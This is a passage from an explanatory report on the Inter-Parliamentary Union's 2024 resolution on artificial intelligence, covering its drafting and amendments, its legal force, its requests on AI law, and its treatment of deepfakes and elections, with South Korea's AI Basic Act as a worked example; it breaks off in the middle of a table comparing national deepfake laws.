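# What the Inter-Parliamentary Union's 2024 resolution on artificial intelligence asks of parliaments and governments

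## What the resolution is, how it was adopted and what force it has

On 17 October 2024 the Assembly of the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organisation of national parliaments, unanimously adopted a resolution called *The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy, human rights and the rule of law*. It has a preamble stating reasons and concerns, and 25 numbered operative paragraphs containing the requests. The subjects of these paragraphs include AI legislation, discrimination, surveillance, jobs, deepfakes (images, videos or recordings made or altered with AI to show a real person doing or saying something they did not) and the digital divide (the gap in connection, equipment and skills between countries or groups within a country). They do not cover military AI, because the IPU had dealt with it in a separate resolution earlier in 2024.

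The resolution is a recommendation from an organisation of parliaments and creates no legal obligation for any state. Its practical effect depends on what those parliaments do with it in their own countries.

### The IPU and its members

Two parliamentarians, William Randal Cremer and Frédéric Passy, founded the IPU in 1889. It is based in Geneva and holds an Assembly twice a year. Its members are national parliaments, not governments, and it calls them Member Parliaments. Each parliament may send up to eight of its members to an Assembly, or ten if the country has at least 100 million inhabitants, and normally has between 10 and 23 votes, depending on population. International bodies such as the European Parliament can become Associate Members, without a vote.

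The IPU had 181 Member Parliaments when its Assembly adopted the AI resolution, according to the official record of the meeting, *Results of the proceedings* (2024). Belize and Brunei Darussalam joined in 2025, according to the IPU's *Impact* page, and in October 2026 the British Group Inter-Parliamentary Union (BGIPU, 2026) announced the admission of Naoero (formerly Nauru) as the 184th member. The IPU wants the parliaments of all 193 UN member states to join. Its current members include Palestine, which is not a UN member state, so at least ten of the 193 have yet to do so.

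One of them is the United States Congress. By BGIPU's account, the US Secretary of State sent the IPU a notice of severance in September 2000 after a decision by Congress, and in 2003 the IPU formally suspended Congress for not paying its contributions. The IPU's President, the Tanzanian parliamentarian Tulia Ackson, met the Speaker of the House of Representatives in 2024 and reported some interest in membership. That October the Governing Council, on which each Member Parliament has three seats, repeated its commitment to readmitting Congress. Congress has not returned. The only new members since then are the three above, and there were no new requests to join at the Council's April 2026 session, according to the IPU's record.

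The US Congress is not a member of the IPU, which is a serious gap for a resolution on AI. Many of the largest AI companies are American, and Congress, the legislature best placed to regulate them, did not help write the resolution and has no duty to consider it. China, India and the Russian Federation are members, and their delegations all proposed amendments.

### How the text came about

An IPU resolution normally starts in one of four Standing Committees. Under the IPU's *Statutes and Rules* (2025), the Assembly appoints rapporteurs, usually two, who write a draft and an explanatory memorandum. Delegates then submit amendments, and the rapporteurs may write a new text that takes account of them. Once the committee settles on a draft, the Assembly votes on it without debating the substance. Bargaining over the wording therefore happens before the final sitting, mostly out of public view.

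The AI resolution's co-Rapporteurs were Canadian MP Michelle Rempel Garner and Tanzanian MP Neema Lugangira, working for the Standing Committee on Democracy and Human Rights. In the explanatory memorandum to their draft, Rempel Garner and Lugangira (2024) trace the resolution to the IPU Assembly in Angola in October 2023, where interested delegates debated the effects of AI on democracy, human rights and the rule of law. In December the two planned a series of online workshops so that parliamentarians could hear from experts before drafting began.

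On 22 January 2024 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Inma Martinez of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental initiative, explained how AI works and who is using it. A workshop on 15 February covered AI's effects on democratic institutions, labour, human rights, warfare and industry. On 6 March officials from the Bahamas, the European Commission and the United Nations discussed regulation and its gaps.

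Later that month the committee held its own debate at the IPU Assembly in Geneva. Speakers from two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, described benefits in health, farming and disaster management, but noted that 2.6 billion people were still offline. At a separate workshop there, participants said that a handful of multinational companies in the Global North should not dictate AI policy. Ackson told them that parliaments had to create a regulatory framework "almost from scratch". The co-Rapporteurs eventually took a more cautious view, also noting in their draft that countries might already have laws they could adapt.

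Rempel Garner and Lugangira's draft resolution, dated 25 July 2024, was short, with ten preambular paragraphs and nine operative ones. The committee received 194 amendments from 26 parliaments, including those of Argentina, China, France, Germany, India, Iran, the Russian Federation, South Africa and Sweden, and another three from the Forum of Women Parliamentarians, the IPU body that brings together women delegates. The parliaments' amendments often conflicted. For example, the July draft was "alarmed" at the considerable impacts of AI on democracy. In the IPU's compilation of the amendments (2024), France proposed calling those impacts negative and Romania adverse, while India proposed replacing "Alarmed" with "Noting". The adopted preamble has "Noting" and neither adjective, though it goes on to list several harms.

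The committee worked through the amendments at sittings on 14, 15 and 16 October. At the last sitting, the co-Rapporteurs presented a revised draft, which the committee adopted by acclamation, without counting votes. The Assembly adopted it unanimously the next day.

Unanimity here means that no delegation objected. The Assembly takes a roll call only when there is opposition, so there is no record of how each parliament voted. The official record lists delegations in Geneva from 129 of the 181 Member Parliaments, including Afghanistan and Myanmar, which attended without a vote. A press release from the Canadian Group of the IPU (2024), *The Canadian Group of the Inter-Parliamentary Union leads the Inter-Parliamentary Union's resolution*, gives a higher figure of 135 parliaments, but the official record is safer to cite.

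The revision increased the number of operative paragraphs, which contain the resolution's requests, from nine to 25. All nine from the July draft remain in some form, as paragraphs 1, 3, 4, 6, 10, 11, 13, 17 and 25 of the adopted text, and most are longer. The other 16 are new. The July draft had no operative paragraph on biased training data, surveillance, employment, cybersecurity or research, and it mentioned women and girls only in the preamble. The preamble grew from ten paragraphs to 15.

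### How to read the 25 paragraphs

The preamble helps explain why the Assembly made its requests but contains none itself, so anyone who wants to hold a parliament to the resolution has to cite an operative paragraph. For example, the Assembly declares itself "alarmed" in the preamble that big technology companies have lobbied to shape rules in their own favour, but no operative paragraph contains a request about lobbying.

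Twelve of these paragraphs begin with "calls for", "calls on" or "calls upon", seven with "urges", three with "invites", and one each with "insists", "recommends" and "notes". In ordinary diplomatic usage "urges" is stronger than "calls on", which is stronger than "invites". However, the IPU's Statutes and the Rules of the Assembly do not define or rank these verbs, and it would be a mistake to rank the requests by them. In paragraph 9 the Assembly "invites" parliaments to ensure that AI does not perpetuate discrimination, which is very demanding. In paragraph 13 it "urges" them to give high priority to debates on AI, which a parliament could do within a month. In paragraph 20 the Assembly only "notes" the need for independent research on AI, so strictly speaking the resolution contains 24 requests and one observation.

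Whom a paragraph of the resolution addresses is more informative than which verb it uses. Twelve paragraphs name parliaments as the actor (4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 12, 13, 14, 16, 18, 19 and 25). Paragraphs 19 and 25 also name the IPU, and paragraph 24 names only the IPU. The remaining twelve name no actor. Some of these still imply action by parliaments, since paragraph 5 describes what the laws in paragraph 4 should contain and paragraph 10 calls for "legislative action". Others, such as paragraph 2 on digital infrastructure and paragraph 15 on the labour market, would fall largely to the executive in most countries.

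The resolution explicitly mentions governments only in paragraph 16, where the Assembly urges parliaments to cooperate with them in making citizens aware of AI's effects on democracy, human rights and the rule of law. We can therefore say fairly precisely what the Assembly wanted from parliaments, but it is harder to show that it wanted a particular step from a government.

The table sorts the paragraphs by subject. The last column shows which of them go back to the July draft.

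| Subject | Paragraphs | Parliaments named in | From the July draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI law | 4 legal frameworks; 5 transparency, accountability and recourse for victims; 6 review of existing law; 22 disclosure by companies | 4, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Women's rights and discrimination | 7 gender-based violence; 8 women and girls in science and technology; 9 bias in data and algorithms | 7, 8, 9 | none |
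| AI-generated content | 10 intimate deepfakes, hate speech and incitement; 11 tools to check where content comes from, and data privacy | none | 10, 11 |
| Surveillance and security | 18 privacy violations and political surveillance; 23 cybersecurity standards | 18 | none |
| Languages, cultures and data | 12 linguistic and cultural diversity; 19 no international decoupling of data sets and models | 12, 19 (with the IPU) | none |
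| Work | 15 labour-market strategies | none | none |
| Research | 20 independent research; 21 sustainable research and development | none | none |
| Attention, skills and public awareness | 13 priority for AI debates; 14 parliamentary capacity; 16 public awareness; 17 education on AI; 25 continued attention to AI | 13, 14, 16, 25 (with the IPU) | 13, 17, 25 |
| International cooperation and the digital divide | 1 cooperation; 2 infrastructure, connectivity and skills; 3 participation of all countries; 24 parliamentary input to multilateral processes | none (24 names the IPU) | 1, 3 |

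### What force it has

Under Article 12 of the Statutes, the Assembly "makes recommendations expressing the views of the Organization". It cannot legislate, but Article 7, in the IPU's *Statutes and Rules* (2024), obliges Member Parliaments to bring IPU resolutions before their own parliament in whatever form suits it best, pass them on to the government, "stimulate their implementation" and tell the IPU Secretariat what they have done and what resulted. Heads of delegation should also report to their parliaments soon after each Assembly, with a copy to the IPU's Secretary General. The 2025 edition keeps all these provisions.

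Most of that duty is procedural. A parliament that debated the AI resolution, sent it to the government and then acted on none of its 25 paragraphs would have done much of what Article 7 requires. Only the requirement to stimulate implementation goes beyond procedure, and it leaves each parliament wide discretion.

A parliament also faces no penalty for ignoring a resolution, though the Statutes do penalize other failures. A parliament two full years behind with its contributions loses its votes unless the Governing Council makes an exception, and one that sends single-sex delegations to two Assemblies in a row loses some of its votes. In April 2026 the Council suspended the rights of Vanuatu, El Salvador, Saint Lucia, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, which had fallen behind with their payments.

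In practice the IPU checks follow-up with a yearly survey. Since 2017 the survey has rotated among parliaments, with each due to report every four years. The IPU's *Annual Members' reporting exercise* (2024) presents the survey as a requirement of Article 6, which it paraphrases as a duty to report each year on follow-up to resolutions. But Article 6 mentions only an annual report by members "of their activities", so Article 7 is the better one to cite for resolutions.

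In 2024, 30 of the 37 parliaments due to report did so (81%), up from 71% the year before. Another eight answered voluntarily. Of the respondents, 76% had passed on the outcomes of the two 2023 Assemblies to their parliament, and 41% had held a debate about their participation in the IPU. In addition, 38% said their parliament had legislated, taken a decision or otherwise acted to follow up IPU outcomes.

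These figures cannot measure the effect of the AI resolution, because the IPU collected the answers between March and July 2024 and the Assembly adopted the text in October. They do give a rough idea of what usually happens to an IPU resolution. Most parliaments that answer circulate it, and well under half report doing anything more substantial. Even these figures may overstate what parliaments do, because parliaments report on themselves and those that don't reply have probably done less than those that do. A law reported as follow-up can also have little connection to a resolution. One of the survey's examples is a cybersecurity law that Liechtenstein passed in May 2023, only two months after that year's first Assembly, and the bill was probably under way before the delegates met.

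The committee added a separate check on the AI resolution, a debate on its implementation at the next Assembly, in April 2025. The general survey also continued. Nelly Mutti, Speaker of Zambia's National Assembly, reported in her *Statement on the Decisions of the 151st Inter-Parliamentary Union Assembly* (2025) that 29 of the 38 parliaments due that year had replied. Each parliament is due only every four years, so one whose turn came in 2024, before there was an AI resolution to report on, is not due again until 2028.

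## Making and reviewing AI law

Operative paragraphs 4, 5, 6, 9, 18, 22 and 23 of the resolution concern the making and content of a general AI law. Paragraphs 8 and 10 also ask for legislation, but on narrower subjects: women's and girls' access to scientific and technical careers, and deepfake intimate images and other harmful AI-generated content. Of the seven general paragraphs, it makes sense for a parliament to begin with paragraph 6, on existing law, because it cannot tell how much new law it needs under paragraph 4 until it knows what existing law covers. The other five concern the content of the law.

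### Reviewing existing law

In paragraph 6, the Assembly invites parliaments to prioritize reviewing existing legislation with civil society, academia and research groups. The aim is to keep advances in AI from opening loopholes in protections for democracy, human rights, the rule of law and State sovereignty. In practice, a committee would list the relevant statutes, such as those on elections, data protection, equality and policing, and ask whether each still works when software does what the drafters assumed a person would do. For example, a ban on discriminatory hiring may depend on proving a manager's intent, which is hard if a ranking model produced the shortlist.

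The paragraph combines ideas from several delegations. In the IPU's compilation of amendments, Sweden proposed "give priority to reviewing", South Africa proposed cooperation with academia and research institutions, and Nicaragua proposed state sovereignty. Sovereignty is a slightly odd fit with the rest, because a government could cite it to restrict foreign AI services that its citizens rely on, while a parliament could cite human rights to limit its own government's use of AI.

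The Assembly set no deadline for the review and did not specify who should carry it out or whether to publish the results. It also did not expressly ask parliaments to amend anything, though they would probably have to do so to "ensure" that no loopholes appear.

A review need not lead to a law about AI. In February 2026 Jamaica's House of Representatives passed a cybercrime law that makes it an offence to publish intimate images without consent. Some members were concerned that the bill did not mention AI. But the House kept the wording technology-neutral so that it covers deepfakes however they are made, according to the IPU's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), a regularly updated tracker.

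### From "quickly develop" to "adopt or maintain"

In their July draft, Rempel Garner and Lugangira called on parliaments to "quickly develop" strong legal frameworks and policies for AI. In paragraph 4 of the adopted text, the Assembly calls on parliaments to "effectively and transparently adopt or maintain" such frameworks and to contribute to global standards. Switzerland proposed the words "adopt or maintain". The Swiss delegation may have taken them from the Council of Europe's convention on AI, since a German amendment uses the same phrase to describe what states commit to under the convention.

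The change removed the request for speed from paragraph 4, so a parliament can spend five years on an AI bill without departing from the paragraph. The change also allows a parliament that already has a strong framework to comply by keeping it.

The resolution is hardest to apply to a country that has no AI statute but considers its general laws sufficient. India's government took this position in its guidelines of November 2025, as the Korean law professor Sangchul Park (2026) notes in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*. It cited existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumer protection and crime, and concluded that India does not currently need a separate AI law. That position would have been hard to reconcile with "quickly develop". It fits "maintain" reasonably well, provided the existing laws are "strong", a word that the Assembly did not define. A country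 whose laws leave obvious gaps cannot make the same argument.

The Assembly also softened the request for a review from "urgently review" to "give priority to reviewing". It kept some urgency elsewhere. In paragraph 18, for example, it calls on parliaments to "accelerate" their efforts against privacy violations.

The IPU's press release on the Assembly, *Global parliamentary community recommits to multilateralism for peace*, does not reflect the change. According to the release, the resolution urges parliaments to "swiftly develop and implement robust legal frameworks", but paragraph 4 contains neither "swiftly" nor "develop". The release also lists four "key demands", all of which match passages in the July draft, and mentions none of the 16 paragraphs added in October. Its writer probably worked from the July draft. Anyone who uses the release to criticize a parliament for being slow is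 relying on a request that the Assembly dropped.

### What the law should contain

In paragraph 5, the Assembly recommends that AI laws require transparency and information when organizations introduce AI systems, confirm that public and private users of AI are accountable for it, and give victims recourse if AI violates their rights. France wrote the paragraph, and the committee added only the words "by AI technology" at the end.

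A statute would have to be much more specific than paragraph 5. If a bank used AI to refuse someone a loan, for example, the law would need to specify whether the bank must tell the applicant, the regulator or the public that it used AI, and which authority can hold the bank to account. It would also need to specify whether the applicant can obtain an explanation, a new decision by a human, compensation or only an investigation. Paragraph 5 also covers only entities that use AI, so a company that builds a system and sells it to the bank is covered only by paragraph 22.

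In that paragraph, which Bahrain wrote, the Assembly urges "standards that require companies to disclose their data usage and decision-making processes". "Data usage" could mean the data a company used to train its model, the personal data it collects from customers, or both. "Decision-making processes" could mean how the software reaches a result or how managers decided to deploy it. A drafter would also have to decide who receives the information and whether companies can withhold trade secrets. A broad exemption for trade secrets could leave very little to disclose. The paragraph does not cover public authorities. Finland had proposed that the logic of AI systems used by authorities be transparent to the public, but the resolution does not include this proposal.

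Paragraph 9, again in French wording, is about discrimination caused by biases in training data and algorithms. For example, a recruitment system trained on a company's past decisions may learn to favour men if those decisions did. A law against this would have to list the protected characteristics, make someone responsible for testing, and allow testers to use sensitive data such as ethnicity. It would also have to set a standard for what counts as discrimination. This is difficult because equal selection rates and equal error rates across groups are both reasonable standards, but a system usually cannot meet both if the groups differ in the outcome it predicts.

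Finland proposed a broader alternative to paragraph 9, under which parliaments would ensure through legislation that AI "is not used in a discriminatory manner". The adopted wording does not clearly cover, for example, a landlord who deliberately uses an unbiased system to screen out an ethnic group.

Paragraph 18, which comes from Thailand, concerns privacy violations caused by "unacceptable AI practices", such as AI-enabled surveillance and biometric categorization (sorting people into groups by their faces or other bodily features) in "unwarranted political surveillance". A statute would have to define these practices, either ban them or set conditions for them, and apply to the police and intelligence services. The word "unwarranted" is a weakness because a government that monitors its opponents will usually claim to have a good reason, and the Assembly did not mention a court or another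 independent body that could judge the claim.

Existing laws differ widely in which uses of AI they prohibit. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) lists eight practices that the European Union's AI Act prohibits, including biometric categorization to deduce certain protected characteristics and real-time remote biometric identification by law enforcement in public spaces. South Korea's AI law prohibits no uses. Either approach could be consistent with paragraph 18, because the Assembly asked parliaments to "tackle" the violations but did not ask for bans.

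Bahrain also wrote paragraph 23, which calls for specific cybersecurity standards for AI, to protect systems against attack and safeguard personal and sensitive data. A legislature would have to decide which systems the standards cover, who writes them, whether they are binding and whether operators must report breaches. The paragraph does not cover restrictions on AI that can carry out cyberattacks, which needs different rules.

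### Is the resolution rights-based and risk-based?

The resolution is often described as "rights-based", which is fair. The preamble begins with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and mentions privacy, discrimination and individual rights. Paragraph 5 provides for victims of rights violations, paragraph 6 for existing human rights protections, and paragraph 18 for fundamental rights and individual freedoms. The Assembly could have gone further, though. The adopted text omits Czechia's proposed statement that human rights "must be respected, protected and promoted throughout the life cycle of AI systems". It also doesn't set out any specific new right, such as a right to an explanation.

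Calling the resolution "risk-based" is much harder to defend. The term normally describes regulation that imposes stricter duties on uses of AI that could do more harm, so a system for diagnosing cancer faces stricter rules than one for recommending films. It appears once in the resolution, in the preamble, where the Assembly acknowledges "ongoing initiatives" that call for a risk-based approach. The phrase comes from a Romanian amendment welcoming the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement of September 2024. The committee kept the amendment's description of the Compact but removed its name.

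Sweden proposed an operative paragraph inviting parliaments to give priority to "reviewing and promoting risk-based legislation". Paragraph 6 of the resolution includes Sweden's wording about priority but not the term "risk-based". The Assembly mentions risks in several places, but it does not call for a law that grades duties by level of risk, so a parliament can follow the resolution with or without one.

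The resolution would also be little help to a parliament that wanted stricter rules for some AI systems than for others. It defines neither AI nor any levels of risk, and it has no clause on the most capable AI models, which some laws single out by the amount of computation used in training. The EU threshold is 10^25 operations, and South Korea's is higher, according to the law firm Daeryun.

### What the delegates proposed and left out

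The adopted resolution omits several proposals that affect whether a law based on it would work. France proposed regulatory bodies to supervise the development of AI and ensure that it respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Without such a body, or an existing regulator with the same powers, the accountability in paragraph 5 could depend on victims suing. Finland wanted officials to supervise the AI systems their authorities use and to be responsible for using them. Thailand asked for "an adequate degree of human oversight of algorithmic decision-making". The resolution also omits an Iranian proposal to limit lawmaking, which called on parliamentarians to refrain from laws that would widen digital divides or disrupt the AI supply chain.

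The resolution also does not mention the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, adopted in May 2024. France, Lithuania and Romania wanted to mention the convention in the preamble, and France's amendment described it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Germany proposed replacing the paragraph on reviewing existing law with one recalling the convention and its encouragement to all states to sign.

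The compilation does not explain why these amendments failed. One plausible reason is that a unanimous text needed the consent of delegations from outside the Council of Europe, including those of China, Iran and the Russian Federation. The preamble refers only to "numerous international and regional initiatives".

A parliament can still press for ratification of the convention on its own. Ratification would create legal obligations, which the IPU resolution cannot do. Members of Portugal's parliament tabled a resolution urging ratification in February 2025, and Park reports that the Swiss government plans to draft a bill implementing the convention by the end of 2026.

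### A worked example: South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea has one of the few comprehensive AI laws already in force. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, ten weeks after the IPU adopted the resolution, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. An amendment passed at the end of December 2025 combined nine bills, according to MLex (2025), and dealt largely with institutions, public-sector innovation and access to AI for vulnerable groups. Some of its provisions did not take effect until 21 July 2026, the Korean newspaper Edaily reported in *Six Months of the AI Basic Act* (2026).

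The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-impact AI". CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), defines this as AI that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights in certain areas. These include health care, hiring, loans, student assessment, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, and decisions by public bodies that affect the public. Edaily reports that industry still disputes the criteria.

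The Act does best on transparency and information, the first requirement of paragraph 5. Under Article 31, operators must tell users in advance that a product or service runs on high-impact or generative AI. They must also label generative AI output and clearly mark content that people could mistake for real. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* adds that Article 3(2) entitles people affected by AI to an explanation of the logic behind its output, as far as technically and reasonably feasible.

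But the duties in Article 31 protect "users", and Park points out that these are often not the people AI affects. When an employer buys a system to screen job applicants, the employer is the user under the science ministry's rules. The applicant, who has more to lose, is only an "affected person" and has no right to advance notice under Article 31. Paragraph 5 does not specify who should receive the information, so the Act arguably satisfies that paragraph's wording while leaving out many of the people it is meant to help.

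The Act's record on accountability is mixed. It applies to both public and private operators, and Article 34 requires those offering high-impact AI to manage risks, protect users, provide human supervision and keep records. Its requirements for human supervision and a named person in charge go further than the resolution. However, paragraph 5 concerns entities that use AI, and Park finds that the ministry's rules moved duties from organizations that deploy AI to developers and distributors. The law therefore mostly protects the employer in the example rather than holding it to account. The Act also excludes AI used solely for defence or national security, according to an overview by NYCU, a university in Taiwan.

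The maximum administrative fine under Korea's AI Basic Act is low, at 30 million won (about $20,000). In September 2025 the ministry announced a grace period of at least one year, as Asia Business Daily reported in *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. In October 2026, *AWS: Korea's AI Basic Act a Reference Case for Global Regulation* (Sim, 2026) still described a first year of guidance rather than punishment. Amazon Web Services regards this approach as a model for other countries, but the Act could regulate the company, so its approval is weak evidence that the approach protects the public.

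The Act is weakest on recourse for victims. Someone can complain to the ministry, which can investigate, order an operator to stop or correct a violation, and fine it for disobeying, but the complainant receives nothing. No heading in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's 2026 list of the Act's articles refers to victims or compensation. A victim would have to rely mainly on other laws that still apply, such as those on personal information.

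Park has opposed an EU-style law since 2021 and belongs to a division of the presidential council on AI strategy, which wants the Act amended, so he is not neutral. But Korean civil society groups, which wanted a stricter law, have a similar complaint. A report published by the digital rights network APC (2025) lists "inadequate rights and remedies for affected persons" among the Act's main problems. The gap is probably real, since critics who disagree about how strict the law should be have found it.

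The Act only partly meets the disclosure request in paragraph 22. Operators of high-impact AI must have a plan to explain the system's criteria and give an overview of its data. They must publish the main elements of that plan, along with those of their risk management plan, their user protection measures and the contact details of the people supervising the system. They may leave out trade secrets, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. This gives the public some information about decision-making and probably less about data. Generative AI outside the high-impact areas is subject only to the notice and labelling duties, whereas paragraph 22 covers companies' "AI applications" in general.

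### What parliaments have done since

The IPU tracker listed parliamentary action on AI in 68 countries by 25 May 2026. The IPU compiled the tracker in February 2025 from information provided by parliaments and updates it monthly. "Action" includes legislative reviews, reports, resolutions, inquiries, working groups and policy discussions. The entry for Switzerland also mentions an exhibition on art and AI at a parliamentary open day. The figure of 68 therefore covers parliaments that have paid some attention to AI, whether or not they have legislated on it.

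Viet Nam, Japan and Singapore count equally towards the 68, but their approaches to AI law differ. Viet Nam's National Assembly passed a dedicated AI law in December 2025, with requirements on data security, notification of AI use and labelling. Japan's law, passed in May 2025, is mainly about promoting AI. It lets the government investigate misuse, name companies and recommend corrections, but Park describes the approach as guidance rather than regulation and penalties. Singapore's parliament had held no comprehensive legislative discussion of AI, though its members often questioned the government about it and it had passed a law on deepfakes during elections.

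At least six of the countries have completed a general AI law since October 2024: South Korea, El Salvador, Japan, Italy, Kazakhstan and Viet Nam. More countries than these have binding AI rules, because the EU's AI Act applies in all EU member states and reduces their need for national laws. The Act's transparency duties and the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models took effect in August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Begins in Earnest* (Lee and Nam, 2026).

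None of this shows that the resolution caused anything. No tracker entry attributes any work to it, and several describe work that began earlier. Peru passed its AI law in 2023, and one chamber of Bahrain's parliament approved a 38-article AI bill in April 2024, six months before the Assembly adopted three paragraphs that used Bahrain's wording. Despite the suggestive timing in South Korea, lawmakers there introduced the first bill in July 2021, according to Park. Where the tracker identifies an outside influence, it is usually the EU's AI Act, as in Brazil, Morocco, Peru and Türkiye. The IPU began collecting the data after the resolution, so there is no earlier count for comparison.

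Individual entries can also be out of date. The entry for Canada describes Bill C-27, which contained the country's proposed AI law, as still under discussion, but the bill expired on 6 January 2025, less than three months after the Assembly adopted the resolution. A bill's explanatory notes or a committee report would be better evidence of influence if they cited one of the resolution's 25 paragraphs as a reason for acting.

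## Deepfakes, disinformation and elections

The adopted resolution does not mention elections. Disinformation appears in two passages of the preamble but in none of the 25 operative paragraphs, so the Assembly expressed concern about it without requesting action. The resolution makes narrower requests on gender-based violence (paragraph 7), on intimate deepfakes, hate speech and incitement to violence (paragraph 10), and on tools for checking where content came from (paragraph 11).

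### What the Assembly asked for

In paragraph 10, the Assembly urges legislative action to prevent both the creation and the distribution of deepfake intimate images, which would cover someone who makes a fake nude image of a colleague and shows it to nobody. For other AI-generated content that propagates hate speech or incites violence, it urges laws against distribution only.

Many laws prohibit only the distribution of such images, as Jamaica's cybercrime bill would. According to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's tracker, an Irish bill of January 2026 would also prohibit creating them, and in March 2026 an Austrian committee discussed a resolution asking for the same ban. A ban on creation is hard to enforce against individuals, because the police may never learn that an image exists. It could be more useful against apps that offer to "undress" people in photographs.

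Paragraph 10 leaves the definitions, including that of hate speech, to the legislature. It doesn't mention consent, though a law without an exception for consent would apply to a digital sex scene even if the actor had agreed to it.

In paragraph 7, the Assembly urges parliaments to prioritize preventing, eliminating and responding to gender-based violence and discrimination that AI generates or facilitates. It calls for better content moderation, accessible and effective ways to report content, and procedures to remove illegal content. The removal procedures depend on paragraph 10, because they don't cover deepfakes that are still legal. The Assembly set no deadline for removal, but in March 2026 a committee of India's lower house recommended that platforms take content down within 24 hours.

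The preamble to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's adopted text explains why so much of this concerns women. It notes that AI-generated deepfakes can harm all women, and that for women in politics they often have the effect of "silencing and excluding them from public and political life". A fake sexual image of a councillor harms her first, but if she resigns or other women decide not to stand, voters also lose candidates. Paragraphs 7 and 10 don't mention democracy, but they therefore protect it in one respect.

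Neither paragraph 7 nor this passage of the preamble matches any amendment from a national delegation. They probably came from the Forum of Women Parliamentarians. According to the IPU's official record, the committee accepted most of the Forum's amendments.

Paragraph 11 asks for tools that let people check the provenance and authenticity of images and other content made by AI, and for protection of personal data. Provenance is the record of where content came from and how someone made or changed it. The July draft by Rempel Garner and Lugangira asked only for tools to determine the provenance of "online images and content". India proposed adding authenticity, accessibility and data privacy, and Sweden wanted to include methods that already exist. The Russian Federation unsuccessfully proposed deleting the paragraph.

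One change made the paragraph worse. The July draft covered tools for any online content, but the paragraph now covers only tools for "AI-generated" content, a term the Philippines had proposed. Someone looking at a suspicious video doesn't yet know whether AI generated it, so a useful tool has to work on genuine recordings too. A parliament would do better to follow the July wording on this point.

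### The election proposals that failed

In their explanatory memorandum, Rempel Garner and Lugangira list election interference among the main points of a workshop at the IPU Assembly in March 2024. Their draft four months later did not include it, and several delegations tried to add it, or disinformation more generally, to the operative text.

Bahrain made the most direct attempt to add election safeguards to the resolution. It submitted five consecutive operative paragraphs, the fourth of which called for "effective legal mechanisms to safeguard the electoral process" from AI-related risks, including false information in the media. The committee adopted the first three word for word as paragraphs 21, 22 and 23, but left out the fourth and a matching paragraph for the preamble.

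France wanted parliaments to take measures against the use of AI in disinformation campaigns that mislead, divide and destabilize societies. Thailand and Denmark tried to widen what is now paragraph 10. Thailand proposed adding "political fake news and disinformation to disrupt democratic processes", and Denmark proposed adding misinformation and disinformation. Germany proposed compulsory watermarking of AI-generated content and wanted the provenance tools to "protect the democratic decision-making process". None of this wording is in the operative paragraphs.

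A second German amendment might have mattered more than any of these. Germany seems to have wanted to replace a call for laws against deepfake "intimate images" with one for laws against deepfake "content, particularly image-based sexual abuse", though the Inter-Parliamentary Union's compilation prints deleted and inserted words together, which makes the change hard to read. The amendment would have extended paragraph 10 to deepfakes of every kind, including fake speeches by candidates. The committee accepted Germany's explanation that most such content is pornographic and mainly targets women and girls, but kept the paragraph limited to intimate images.

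It is not clear why the committee rejected these proposals. The official record gives no reasons, and neither does the report of the Canadian Group of the Inter-Parliamentary Union, whose delegation included one of the co-Rapporteurs.

The report by the French delegation, the Groupe français de l'Union interparlementaire, misleadingly lists a warning about disinformation campaigns among the French amendments that the committee adopted. The final resolution contains no such paragraph, and its preamble's language on disinformation is much closer to a South African amendment.

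### A fake withdrawal two days before the vote

In October 2025, a few days before Ireland's presidential election, a deepfake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She was far ahead in the polls and still won, but the fake might have changed the result of a closer contest.

Paragraph 10 does not cover the recording, because it is not intimate, contains no hate speech and does not incite violence. Paragraph 7 would apply only if the fake were a form of gender-based violence or discrimination, and a false withdrawal could just as easily target a man. Paragraph 11 would help somewhat, because voters and journalists with good tools could check the recording, but it doesn't ask for a law against making or spreading it.

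In paragraph 6, the resolution asks parliaments to review existing law for loopholes in the protection of democracy. A review in the United Kingdom might find one in section 106(5) of the Representation of the People Act 1983, which makes it an illegal practice to knowingly publish a false statement that a candidate has withdrawn. The provision applies to an AI-generated recording as well as a leaflet, but only if the publisher's purpose is to get another candidate elected. A prankster, or a foreign agency that simply wanted to discredit the election, could fall outside it. The gap existed before AI, but it mattered less when faking a candidate's voice took a skilled impersonator.

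A review would also have to consider how quickly the law can respond, because a prosecution six months later does not help voters who stayed at home. Parliament might let an electoral authority issue an immediate public correction, or give courts an emergency procedure for ordering platforms to remove the recording. The resolution does not specifically ask for these measures, but nothing in it prevents them.

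### Recommendation 2 of the Kuala Lumpur Declaration

The gap narrowed in November 2025, when parliamentarians and staff meeting in Malaysia issued the *Kuala Lumpur Declaration* (2025), which builds on the resolution. Its opening paragraphs mention the risk that AI could undermine public trust in elections. Under Recommendation 2, parliaments would bring political parties together to agree on shared rules, codes of conduct and, "where appropriate", regulation of AI in political life. The rules should cover the use of AI in election campaigns, simulated politicians, false or misleading political information, and gender-based violence involving technology.

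This clearly covers the fake withdrawal, but an agreement between parties binds only those parties. It would discourage a rival campaign from releasing the recording but would do little about an anonymous account or a foreign government. The phrase "where appropriate" also lets a parliament stop at a voluntary code. And the Declaration is not a resolution of the IPU Assembly, so the duty in the IPU's Statutes to bring resolutions before parliament does not apply to it.

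Danish parties had already tried something like this in June 2024, when they reached a preliminary agreement not to use deepfakes to imitate politicians or parties without their consent, and to make manipulated content easy for the public to identify. The tracker has no information on whether they have kept to it. Such an agreement is quick to make and raises few free-expression problems because it applies only to the parties. It makes sense as a first step, provided that a parliament is prepared to do more.

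### How three countries have legislated

Cyprus, Colombia and Chile have passed laws on deepfakes since the Assembly adopted the resolution, and each country punishes a different offence. The table is based on the tracker's short summaries, so anyone drafting a bill will need to read the statutes.

| Law | What it targets | Remedy or penalty | Would it cover the fake withdrawal? |
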